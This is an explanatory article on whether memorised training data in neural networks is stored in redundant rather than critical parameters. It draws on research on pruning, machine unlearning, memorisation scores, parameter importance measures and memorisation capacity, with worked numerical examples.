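# Redundant and critical parameters in neural networks: where memorised information is stored

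## What do redundant, critical and memorised mean?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by running the network on examples and correcting its errors. A trained network can handle inputs that were not in its training data, such as a new photograph of a dog. It also gets some training examples right, or reproduces some training texts word for word, only because those items were in the data, which researchers call memorisation. The same set of weights produces both general ability and memorised detail, and it is an open question how far the two depend on different weights within it.

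Some researchers argue that memorised information and general knowledge are stored in largely separate weights. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that memorised information is "primarily stored in redundant parameters", meaning weights that matter little to the data one wants to keep, while critical weights mostly carry general knowledge. It adds that redundant weights need not hold memorised information exclusively. If this is right, a company that has to delete one customer's data from a network could reset the redundant weights and keep the rest, which would take far less computation than retraining.

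The claim comes in three versions:

1. Dependence: memorised examples depend more than other examples on parameters the general task can spare.
2. Storage: most memorised content sits in those parameters.
3. Removal: taking those parameters out erases the content at little cost.

Evidence for one version does not necessarily support the others. Suppose that resetting some spare weights lowers accuracy by 30 points on memorised images and by 10 on ordinary ones. That supports dependence, but it doesn't show how much memorised content is stored in the other weights. A claim about storage also has to account for the number of spare weights, because they can make up most of a network. Wei and colleagues reset 30 to 40% of the weights in their networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 80 to 85% for CIFAR-100, its hundred-class counterpart. If memorised content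 were spread evenly, 80% of the weights would hold 80% of it, so "most" is a weak finding unless the share of content clearly exceeds the share of weights. Removal can succeed even if most of the content is stored elsewhere, since one wrong word is enough to break a long recitation and damage almost anywhere might cause that. Removal can also fail even if the spare weights store most of the content, because those that survive may hold a second copy.

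### Training, pruning and unlearning

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some data. For each weight, the training algorithm computes a gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. An image classifier outputs a probability for each possible label, and a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Weights are grouped into neurons, channels (groups of neurons that detect one pattern across an image), layers and, in language models, attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token feeds into the next prediction. Experimenters measure general ability by testing the network on data they kept out of training.

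Pruning means setting chosen weights, neurons or heads to zero. The practice long predates interest in memorisation. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, LeCun, Denker and Solla (1989) removed unimportant weights, hoping that the network would generalise better, learn faster and need fewer training examples. Work on memorisation often resets weights instead. Wei and colleagues replace the chosen weights with new random values, drawn in the same way as the initial weights, and then fine-tune the network by training it further on the data they want to keep. Fine-tuning makes the result harder to interpret. A test before it shows what the original weights contributed, but a test afterwards also reflects what the network has relearned or lost during fine-tuning.

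Unlearning means changing a trained network so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in the training set. The data to remove is the forget set, and the rest is the retained set. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, compare the changed network with a retrained baseline, which is a network trained from scratch on the retained set alone. They count unlearning as successful if both networks give the same distribution of outputs on the forget set. The forget set cannot influence the retrained baseline, but producing that baseline requires a full training run, so people look for shortcuts.

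Wei and colleagues work with federated learning, in which several parties ("clients") train one network without pooling their data. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier across ten clients, then, as a baseline, retrained it three times without one client's images. The original network classified 99.4% of that client's images correctly, compared with 79 to 80.5% for the retrained ones. So a network that has forgotten the images should still get about four in five of them right, because it can learn enough from the other clients' data. An unlearning method that reduced accuracy on them to zero would also have destroyed general knowledge.

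Training involves random choices, so the weights of two networks trained on identical data end up as far apart as those of two networks trained on different data. Wei and colleagues measured a straight-line distance of 141.9 between the weights of two of the retrained networks, and 141.8 between those of one retrained network and the original. Researchers therefore judge unlearning by comparing outputs rather than weights. For the same reason, "the weights that hold this example" can only describe one particular trained network, since another run may store the example in different weights.

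### Three kinds of evidence for memorisation

A correct answer on a training example does not show that the network memorised it. Most photographs of cats are easy to label for any network that has seen enough other cats. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this observation into a score. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $S$ the training set, and $(x_i, y_i)$ one example with its label. Then

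$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $h$ is a trained network and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without example $i$. The probabilities run over the randomness of training. Suppose networks trained with a certain photograph label it correctly 98% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 22% of the time. The score is 0.98 − 0.22 = 0.76, above the 0.5 that Feldman offers as a possible threshold. A typical cat might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02. Feldman also shows that, averaged over possible datasets, the mean score equals the expected gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. If a procedure typically reaches 100% on its training data and 75% on new data, its average score is about 0.25.

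Computing the score directly means removing each example in turn and retraining many times without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that this would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. They instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so each example was present in about 70% of the runs and absent from the rest. This let them use the same set of runs to estimate the score for every example. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These networks had fewer similar images to learn from than networks trained on all the data, so the estimates are probably somewhat higher than the scores for the full dataset.

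About 32% of ImageNet examples scored 0.3 or more. These were a mixture of unusual but correct images, outliers and labelling errors. Removing them all from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. Memorised examples therefore contribute to test accuracy. A network that memorises the only picture of a rare bird may recognise other pictures of that bird as a result, and the weights used for the memorised picture are then also used for the general task. This makes it harder to separate memorised content from general ability, as the claim requires.

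Wei and colleagues compute a variant of the score by removing a client's whole dataset rather than one example, and averaging over three retrained networks. The two scores can differ. If one client holds two near-identical photographs, removing either one changes little, because the network can still learn the label from the other, but removing both may change a lot. Wei and colleagues also rank the examples and treat the top 20% as memorised, whatever their scores. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with data shared evenly among clients, they split that top 20% into four groups. In three of the groups, the retrained baseline was right on at least 98% of the examples without having seen them, so by Feldman's definition those examples were hardly memorised.

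Other experimenters create memorised examples on purpose. They give some training images a random wrong label, or feed in images of pure noise, so that the network can't work out the answer from the rest of the data and has to learn it by rote. Networks are good at this. Feldman cites earlier work in which standard training reached over 90% accuracy on an ImageNet labelled entirely at random. This method lets the experimenter know from the outset which examples are memorised, without training thousands of networks. The drawback is that a network learning to label a truck "frog" has to override the correct answer it would otherwise give, and it may do so with different weights from those it uses for a rare but correctly labelled truck.

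Some evidence suggests that the two methods measure different things. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares each CIFAR-100 image's Feldman score with a network's accuracy at predicting a randomly assigned label for that image, and finds no correlation. Feldman's scores cluster at both ends of their range, while random-label accuracy roughly follows a bell curve. According to the paper, this is because Feldman's score depends on how well the rest of the data predicts the label, a factor that random labels remove. Results obtained with random labels may therefore not hold for naturally memorised images, and vice versa.

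The usual evidence that a language model has memorised a text is that it can recite it. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, count a training text as memorised if the model, given its first $k$ tokens, produces the next $k$ tokens exactly while always choosing the most likely next token. They use $k$ = 16, 32 and 50. GPT-2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters, recited 5,590 texts from its corpus at $k$ = 16 and 4,800 at $k$ = 50. Under this test of verbatim memorisation, one wrong token out of fifty is enough for a text to count as non-memorised. The test also counts passages that any competent model would complete, such as a numbered sequence, because it makes no comparison with a network trained without the text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave a comparison with equally predictable, non-memorised text to future work. The survey *Memorization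 in deep learning* (2024) presents a version of Feldman's score for text, called counterfactual memorisation, alongside the original. Computing it requires networks trained without the text.

"Stored content" means different things in different experiments. In a language model, it can be a passage of readable text that the model can output. In a classifier, it is whatever makes one label more probable for a particular image. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues stress that a classifier holds no literal copy of its training images.

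### Measuring importance

On a stated set of data, a parameter is redundant if an experimenter can remove or reset it with little loss of performance, and critical if removing it causes a large loss. The direct test is to remove the parameter and measure performance again. Testing millions or billions of weights one at a time would take too much computation, so researchers remove larger units or use measures that approximate the result with less computation.

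The quickest measure to compute is the size of the weight, on the assumption that a weight near zero contributes little. Another is the size of its gradient. If a small change to a weight barely affects the loss, the weight looks unimportant. Wei and colleagues rank weights this way, using the average gradient over the clients whose data should stay. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues multiply each weight by its gradient and add up the results over a channel. The product is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero.

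A single weight is enough to show how these measures go wrong. Let the loss be

$$L=\tfrac12 h\,(w-w^*)^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the value that training settles on and $h$ is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss climbs on either side. The gradient is $h(w-w^*)$, so at $w=w^*$ it is zero. Removing the weight means setting $w=0$, and the loss rises from zero to $\tfrac12 h (w^*)^2$. Compare two such weights:

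| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature $h$ | 4 | 0.01 |
| Trained value $w^*$ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gradient at $w^*$ | 0 | 0 |
| Loss added by removal | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Weight B is four times as large as weight A, but removing it does one twenty-fifth of the damage. Pruning by size would therefore wrongly remove A first. The gradient and weight times gradient can't distinguish the two weights either, since both measures are zero for A and B. A zero gradient shows that the loss is at a minimum with respect to the weight, but not how steeply the loss rises around that minimum or how far the weight is from zero.

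Using gradients on retained data to select weights has another problem. If training reached an exact minimum of the loss over all the data, the total gradients from the retained set and the forget set would cancel for every weight. A weight with a small total gradient on the retained set would then have an equally small one on the forget set, so the gradient could not identify weights that matter only to the data being removed. Real networks stop short of an exact minimum, and their gradients vary from weight to weight. Any success the measure has in practice must come from this gap between real and ideal training, or from the steps that follow the selection.

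LeCun and colleagues set out to replace the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency" (saliency being the importance of a weight) with a measure based on curvature, the second derivatives written as $h$ in the example. For weights A and B, the measure gives exactly the right increases in loss, 0.5 and 0.02, because the example includes no other effects. In a real network it is an approximation, and the original version also ignores interactions between weights because it uses only the diagonal of the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives. Hassibi and Stork (1992) argued in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* that pruning by size and pruning by LeCun's method both often remove the wrong weights, and they used the full Hessian instead.

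Fisher information, which is closely related to curvature, is a matrix that measures how much the network's output changes when its parameters are changed slightly, averaged over some data. Its diagonal gives one number per weight, which researchers often estimate by squaring the gradient for each example and then averaging. If one image pushes a weight up with a gradient of −2 and another pushes it down with a gradient of +2, the average gradient is zero but the average square is 4. Averaging before squaring would therefore hide the weight's effect on both images. The full matrix also describes the effect of changing several weights together, which single-weight measures miss.

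All of these numbers depend on the data used. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro looked for redundant attention heads by fitting an on/off switch to each of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads, with a penalty for every head left on and another for any rise in loss. When they measured the loss on WikiText-103, a set of encyclopedia articles, the procedure switched off 729 heads. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it switched off 558. At least 171 heads were therefore redundant for the encyclopedia text but kept for LAMBADA. Heads in GPT-2-XL can be called redundant only with respect to particular data, and "the general task" in the three versions of the claim always means a particular test that an experimenter chose.

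The choice of data also explains why two papers use seemingly opposite terms for the parameters they reset. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues call theirs "critical", meaning critical for the forget set, while Wei and colleagues call theirs "redundant", meaning redundant for the retained set. The same weight can be both, and a weight that serves only the forget set is both by definition. Experiments have to establish whether networks contain many such weights and whether memorised examples rely on them.

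### Not needed, or backed up elsewhere

"Redundant" has two everyday senses, and the claim works with only one of them. It can mean unnecessary, like an employee the firm does not need, or duplicated, like a hard drive whose contents are also stored on another drive.

Suppose a weight helps a network recall one memorised example, and removing it leaves general accuracy unchanged. If the weight is redundant because the general task does not need it, and nothing else carries the same information, removing it makes the network forget the example. If it is redundant because other weights duplicate what it does, the network still recalls the example. The removal version of the claim requires "redundant" to mean "not needed for the general task", and backups of memorised content count against it.

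Backups of general knowledge can also mislead a test that removes neurons one at a time. If either of two neurons is enough to recognise a wheel, removing one leaves accuracy unchanged, so the test marks both as redundant. But if both are removed, the network can no longer recognise wheels. Experimenters can detect this by testing removals jointly, as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro do when they fit all their switches at once, or by removing units in growing groups and checking for a sudden drop in accuracy.

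Wei and colleagues use "redundant" in both senses in the same paper. Their theoretical part borrows a scheme that divides information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts, and uses "redundancy" for what the network learns from both the forget set and the retained set. Unlearning should preserve this shared knowledge, but it should reset what they call "redundant parameters". From here on, a "redundant" parameter is one that a stated set of data does not need, and "backed up" describes content with a second copy elsewhere.

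## Why might memorised examples settle in parameters the general task can spare?

The argument has two parts. First, a large network has more parameters than its general task needs, which leaves some free for other uses. Second, a pattern shared by thousands of examples influences the parameters during training thousands of times more strongly than a detail found in only one. Shared patterns should therefore settle in the parameters that affect the average loss most, while the details of single examples settle where they disturb the rest least. Both parts have some experimental support, but neither is enough to show where memorised content goes. The idea of free parameters is also harder to defend for language models, because their training data far exceed what they could store.

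### How many parameters are spare?

The best-known version of the idea of spare parameters comes from Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They pruned trained networks and found sparse subnetworks that, when trained from the start on their own, reached similar test accuracy to the full network in a similar number of steps.

The number of weights a language model can spare depends on whether it is trained again after losing them. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) pruned LLaMA-2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, and measured its perplexity on encyclopedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model that always split its probability evenly between 20 possible next tokens would have a perplexity of 20. Before pruning, LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity was 5.47.

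| Weights removed | SparseGPT (removal in one go), no retraining | SparseGPT, then retraining | Gradual removal during retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.41 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.75 | 13.48 |

Jang and colleagues gradually removed up to 99% of the weights and still reached a perplexity of 19.67. But the original network stopped working when it lost 90% or 99% of its weights, so that share wasn't redundant there. Retraining lets the remaining weights take over the work of the missing ones. The results show that a network with a tenth of the weights can learn to do much of the task, but the full-size network may still have been using the rest. Lottery ticket results have the same limitation, since the subnetworks have to be trained before they perform well.

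The memorisation argument needs weights that the general task can lose without retraining, and there are fewer of those. *The Unseen Frontier* (2025) reports that LLaMA-2-7B, pruned without retraining by a method called L-ADMM, has a perplexity of 6.80 with half its weights removed, 9.40 with 60% removed and 20.56 with 70% removed. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work by Jaiswal and colleagues, according to which a pretrained language model can lose 30 to 50% of its weights without retraining. So perhaps half the weights are redundant for predicting ordinary text, if one accepts a rise in perplexity from 5.47 to 6.80 as a small loss.

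Perplexity also understates the damage. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also tested pruned models on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks. The paper's method, which retrains a small set of weights between rounds of pruning, gave LLaMA-2-7B a perplexity of 20.98 at 90% sparsity, but the model's average accuracy fell from 60.21% to 38.84%. A version pruned so crudely that its perplexity reached the tens of thousands still scored 32.84%, because many of the questions are multiple choice and some guesses are correct. The carefully pruned model therefore kept only about a fifth of the original's lead over the crudely pruned one. A weight can be nearly redundant for predicting the next word of ordinary text and still matter for answering questions.

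Larger models seem to have more parameters to spare. According to *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), pruning 20% of the 32-billion-weight Qwen3-32B lowered its average accuracy by about 1 point, from 72.12% to 71.09%. The same pruning lowered the 4-billion-weight version's accuracy by 2.4 points.

### Single weights that a network cannot lose

Some weights matter far more than others. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on a set of standard tasks fell from 70.11% to 35.14%, about what guessing would give, and perplexity on encyclopedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they instead kept that weight and removed 7,000 of the largest others, some of them larger than it, accuracy fell only to 69.22% and perplexity rose only to 6.08.

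They call such a parameter a super weight. It sits in an early layer and multiplies an already large signal into an enormous one. That signal passes through all the later layers at the same strength, whatever the prompt, and one of its effects is to lower the probability of very common words. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the enormous signal by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must affect the network in other ways too.

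Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removal in five models, using positions published by Yu's team or found by the same method, and all five collapsed. Perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B and about 4,400 in OLMo-7B. In five other models they removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the effect is not universal, but the five unaffected models may have super weights that a search by size misses. Yu's team had already found that a super weight need not be the largest, and they searched for spikes in the network's internal signals instead. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes something similar on a larger scale. In models built from many interchangeable blocks ("experts"), a very small number of blocks play a pivotal role.

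The argument requires some parameters to be critical and thousands of others to be nearly irrelevant. Super weights confirm this, but they don't show that critical weights are free of memorised detail. Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights in OLMo-1B, keeping the rest frozen. The loss on the training data fell, but perplexity on new text rose sharply and accuracy on a science quiz fell from 60.65% to chance level. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the same layers, accuracy rose to 64.18%. Size is a poor guide to importance, so most of the large weights were probably not critical. Still, memorised detail went into the large weights when only those could change, so the experiment gives no sign that it avoids the kind of weight that tends to matter most.

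### How much can a network memorise?

Counting weights gives a rough idea of a network's spare room, but information can also be measured in bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence therefore carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and knowing one sequence did not help predict another. Encoding a sequence takes all 704 bits with an untrained network, but almost none with a network that has memorised it. The total bits saved across the dataset measure how much the network has stored.

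As the dataset grew, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights at 32-bit rather than 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra bits did not hold memorised data. These figures are lower bounds, because training might not find the most compact way to store the sequences. At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with 1.5 billion weights, about the size of GPT-2-XL, could hold 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes.

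Estimates of storage capacity vary with the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and the low end comes from experiments on made-up facts. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in very small networks trained on random labels. At that rate, the same 1.5 billion weights would hold about 147 megabytes.

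Image classifiers have plenty of room to memorise labels by any of these estimates. With ten classes, memorising one image's label takes at most 3.3 bits, so the labels of 50,000 images take at most about 166,000 bits. If the lowest rate applied to image classifiers, one with a million weights could store every label in about a fifth of its capacity.

Language models, by contrast, are trained on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 of that. They also trained networks on increasing amounts of real text. The networks memorised individual texts until they reached capacity. Beyond that point, they stored less about each text, and their predictions on unseen text improved. Morris and colleagues suggest that a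 network without room to store texts separately has to share information between them, which leads it to general patterns. Once the dataset was large enough, the networks reproduced training texts no more often than texts they had never seen.

A full network has no idle capacity. Any capacity that stores a memorised text could instead have stored a general pattern that lowers the loss on other texts, so memorising the text has to lower the loss by at least as much, for instance because the text appears many times in the data. (Morris's team had removed duplicates.) The argument must then be the weaker one that memorised texts occupy the weights that general ability needs least, and removing the texts would do some harm to that ability.

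The amount of memorised text may be small, though. The 4,800 fifty-token passages that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro extracted from GPT-2-XL come to about half a megabyte even at a generous 16 bits per token, less than a thousandth of the 675 megabytes. GPT-2-XL can surely reproduce more than they tested, but a network full to capacity could still store its reproducible text in a small set of weights. Capacity figures can't show whether it does, because they give only a total for the whole network, and Morris's random sequences gave the network no general task to learn.

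A network with room to memorise its training examples doesn't always do so. Song and Ye trained small networks to divide numbers in modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a prime. With the prime 113, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits, which a network of about 55,000 weights could store at 0.785 bits per weight. Yet networks somewhat larger than that learned the general rule straight away, without first going through a phase in which they were right only on the training examples. That phase appeared consistently only in even larger networks.

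Their explanation is a race between two learning speeds. To time memorisation on its own, they gave the networks an equal amount of random data. The number of passes through the data that this took was about

$$T_{\mathrm{mem}}\approx 12.1\,e^{11.1 f},$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Filling a tenth takes about 37 passes and filling half takes about 3,100. Larger networks therefore memorise the same data much faster, and the size at which memorising became as fast as learning the rule roughly matched the size at which networks began to memorise first. The match had a consistent offset, and timing the two processes separately leaves out any interference between them. Even so, spare capacity seems to act by making memorisation quick, and what a network memorises depends on how soon a general rule makes memorising unnecessary.

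### Many examples against one

Shared patterns have an advantage over single examples during training because the gradient that updates the weights is the mean of the gradients for each example. If all $|D|$ examples push a weight the same way with strength 1, the average push is 1, but if only one example does, it is $1/|D|$, or 0.00002 for a dataset of 50,000.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, apply the same reasoning to Fisher information, which is also an average over examples:

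$$F=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}F_x.$$

Here $F_x$ is the contribution of example $x$. These contributions are summed and divided by $|D|$, so a weight change that affects only one example usually has lower curvature than one that affects many. Memorised details should therefore lie in low-curvature directions, which are combinations of weight changes that barely alter the average loss.

A network with two weights and 1,000 training examples shows the argument at its best. For 999 of the examples the output is $w_1$ and the correct answer is 1. The last example is mislabelled: its output is $w_1+w_2$ and its label is −1. The average loss is

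$$L=\frac{1}{1000}\left[999\cdot\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2+\tfrac12(w_1+w_2+1)^2\right].$$

Training can bring the average loss to zero only with $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-2$. The curvature of the loss is 1 for $w_1$ and 0.001 for $w_2$. Setting $w_2$ to zero returns the output for the mislabelled example to 1, its correct answer, and leaves the outputs for the other 999 examples unchanged. The average loss rises by 0.002. The claims about dependence, storage and removal all hold in this network.

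They hold because the odd example has its own weight. Suppose the same network were built from two other weights, $v_1$ and $v_2$, with $w_1=(v_1+v_2)/\sqrt2$ and $w_2=(v_1-v_2)/\sqrt2$. It can compute the same outputs, but each weight now affects both the ordinary examples and the odd one. Both weights have a curvature of about 0.5, so both look critical, and setting either one to zero spoils the answer for all 999 ordinary examples. The memorised detail still lies in a low-curvature direction, the one that raises $v_1$ and lowers $v_2$ by the same amount, but resetting individual weights can't remove it without damaging the ordinary answers. The averaging argument is about directions, so it supports the claim about redundant weights only if those directions line up with single weights.

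It is also nearly true by definition, since removing a direction that affects only one example leaves the others unchanged. The substantive assumption is that memorised examples have such directions, and it could fail in several ways.

Memorised items may not be rare. A passage that appears 1,000 times in a language model's training data contributes 1,000 times to the average. If the passages most likely to be memorised are the repeated ones, they are also the least diluted.

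Examples also differ in how much they contribute to the Fisher information. For a network choosing between two labels, an example's contribution is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to one of them. This factor is 0.0099 at 99% confidence and 0.24 at 60%, so an example the network is unsure about can count about 24 times as much as one it is sure about, if the weights affect both outputs equally strongly.

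Memorised examples may also rely on shared patterns. When Bernstein and colleagues added images of pure noise to a set of photographs, the ordinary photographs contributed mostly to the high-curvature directions of the first layer and the noise images mostly to the low-curvature ones, as the argument predicts. When they instead mislabelled some photographs, the mislabelled and correctly labelled ones contributed in the same ratio across the whole range of curvature. A mislabelled truck still looks like a truck, so the network probably processes it with the same features as any other truck.

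The averaging argument also predicts an order of learning. Shared patterns dominate the gradient at first. Once the network has learned them, their errors shrink and the odd examples become the main source of change. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit et al., 2017) supports this prediction with evidence that networks tend to learn simple, shared structure before they fit noisy examples. But the examples learned later aren't necessarily stored in different weights, because the network can still adjust the ones it set early on. In one of Bernstein and colleagues' experiments, a small network that had to infer rules from sequences of numbers became somewhat worse at inferring new rules as it memorised the ones it was trained on.

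### Does memorising take a bigger network?

If a network needs more parameters to reproduce its training set than to learn the general pattern, the extra parameters would be a plausible place to store memorised content. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes this case for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the network estimates the score function, which gives the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable.

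This function has two versions. The true score describes the full range of possible images that the training set came from. The empirical score describes only the $n$ training images, and a network that computed it exactly would produce only copies of them. Training favours the empirical score because it gives the lowest possible loss on the training images. The paper proves that, for data in well-separated clusters, the two versions still differ substantially in loss when little noise remains, unless the training set is enormous. A large enough network with a good training algorithm will therefore move towards copying.

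The paper then builds a network to approximate each version of the score and counts its non-zero parameters. Ignoring logarithmic factors, approximating the empirical score to within error $\epsilon$ takes about $n$ parameters, with one batch for each training image. Approximating the true score to the same error takes about $\epsilon^{-d/(2\beta)}$ parameters regardless of the size of the training set, where $d$ is the number of values in an image and $\beta$ measures how smooth the data distribution is.

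The abstract presents this as proof that copying requires a network that grows with $n$, but the theorem only gives upper bounds. Networks of these sizes are enough, though smaller ones might be too. The second count is also large in practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with $\beta=2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ the count is $10^{768}$, far more than any training set would require. The comparison therefore supports the idea only as a statement about growth, that adding training images makes copying harder but doesn't change the general pattern.

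The paper also tests pruning on a diffusion model trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. It counts a generated image as a copy if the image is at least three times closer to its nearest training image than to the next nearest. By that standard, 73.8% of the model's output was copied. Removing the 20% of attention heads that scored as least important, then training further on the same images, reduced this to 68.6%. Removing a random 20% reduced it to 66.9%.

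Removing the least important heads reduced copying slightly less than removing heads at random. It should have reduced copying more if copied content sat mainly in those heads. Copying fell in both cases, which fits the simpler explanation that a smaller network has less room to memorise. Removing the least important heads did protect image quality. FID, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images (lower is better), was 15.1 after pruning by importance and 17.1 after random pruning, compared with 15.5 for the original network.

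The test counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. The paper measured importance on the training images, with extra weight on the low-noise steps where copying helps most. A head devoted to copying could therefore have scored as important and been kept. The further training could also have restored some of what pruning removed.

### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues express the whole argument in a linear model simple enough to solve exactly. Each example has $r$ informative features, which determine its $r$ correct labels, one for each feature. It also has $d$ "barcode" features, which are random noise. They identify the example but carry no information about its correct labels. In the training data, some labels have the wrong sign, and the model learns to predict the labels from all the features.

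Suppose there are $n=1000$ examples, with $r=10$, $d=200$, labels of +1 or −1, and a 10% chance that any label is flipped. On average, a training label equals 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the true one. The model can learn this part from the informative features. The remainder is ±0.2 when the label is right and ±1.8 when it is wrong, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36. Over ten labels, the total variance is 3.6, which the paper writes as $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$.

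No feature truly predicts this remainder. But with 200 random features and only 1,000 examples, some barcodes will line up with some of the flips by chance, and the fitting procedure uses every such coincidence to lower the training loss. That is how this model memorises. On a new example the barcodes are fresh random numbers, so the coefficients that helped in training now only add error. Deleting the coefficients for the barcode features after training removes it, and the expected squared error on clean data falls by

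$$\Delta R=\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}.$$

The fraction is 200/789 = 0.253, so the gain is 3.6 × 0.253 = 0.91. About 0.45 of error remains, mostly because the model still outputs 0.8 where the correct value is 1. In this example, deleting the memorised part removes about two thirds of the error without harming the general task.

In the formula, the gain is larger when there are more barcode features or label errors, because both increase harmful memorisation. More data makes chance coincidences rarer, so the gain drops from 0.91 with 1,000 examples to about 0.07 with 10,000.

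The formula holds only if $n-r$ is greater than $d+1$, so that the examples clearly outnumber the barcodes and the model cannot memorise everything. With the numbers above, the barcodes account for only about a fifth of the remainder in the training labels, whereas the image classifiers in Bernstein's experiments fitted every training label, right or wrong. The model's assumptions also include much of what needs to be shown. Its memorised content has its own features from the outset and is always wrong, so deleting it can only help. Feldman and Zhang found that many memorised photographs are unusual but correct, so deleting memorised content from a real network can also remove something useful.

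Even within the model, deletion works this cleanly only for someone who knows which features are the barcodes. Someone editing a real network has to infer it, for example by keeping the directions in which the data vary most and discarding the rest. Every barcode feature has a true variance of 1. In a finite sample, though, chance makes the noise look more variable in some directions than in others, and a genuine feature stands out from it only if its own variance exceeds

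$$1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}.$$

Here the threshold is $1+\sqrt{200/990}=1.45$. An informative feature with a variance of 3 is safe. One with a variance of 1.3 has a higher true variance than any barcode, but the sample is too small to reveal the difference. The directions found in the data mix that feature with noise, so discarding them discards part of both. With 10,000 examples, the threshold falls to 1.14 and the same feature is safe.

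The best amount to delete depends on how noisy the labels are. When few labels are wrong, Bernstein and colleagues find that it is best to delete nothing, because the harm from losing weak features outweighs the benefit of removing noise. At higher error rates, it is best to delete some directions and keep the rest. The features most at risk are those that vary little across the data, which can happen because they are rare. A pattern that appears in 2% of examples with a strength of 5 has a variance of about 0.5, so it would fall far below the threshold, however useful it is in those examples.

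## Does resetting unimportant weights make an image classifier forget what it memorised?

The first evidence came from research on pruning. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) examined which images a classifier gets wrong after pruning. At each of several pruning levels, they trained 30 networks, removing weights gradually during training, and compared them with 30 unpruned networks. They counted a test image as affected by pruning if the label the pruned networks gave it most often differed from the label the unpruned networks gave it most often.

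On ImageNet, removing 90% of the weights lowered test accuracy only from 76.68% to 72.60%, but it affected 10.27% of the test images. Those images were already hard for unpruned networks, which got 39.81% of a sample of them right, compared with 76.75% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues also showed 1,230 images to 85 people without telling them which ones pruning had affected. The participants found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of the affected images and 8.90% of the others. They said 43.55% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others.

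This resembles Feldman and Zhang's description of memorised images as a mixture of unusual cases, outliers and labelling errors. But Hooker's team used test images, which the networks had never trained on, so pruning can't have erased a memory of them. It may have erased memories of similar training images that had helped the networks recognise the test images. Or the affected images may have been so close to the boundary between two classes that almost any change to the network would alter their classification. And because pruning took place during training, the smaller networks may never have learned the rare cases.

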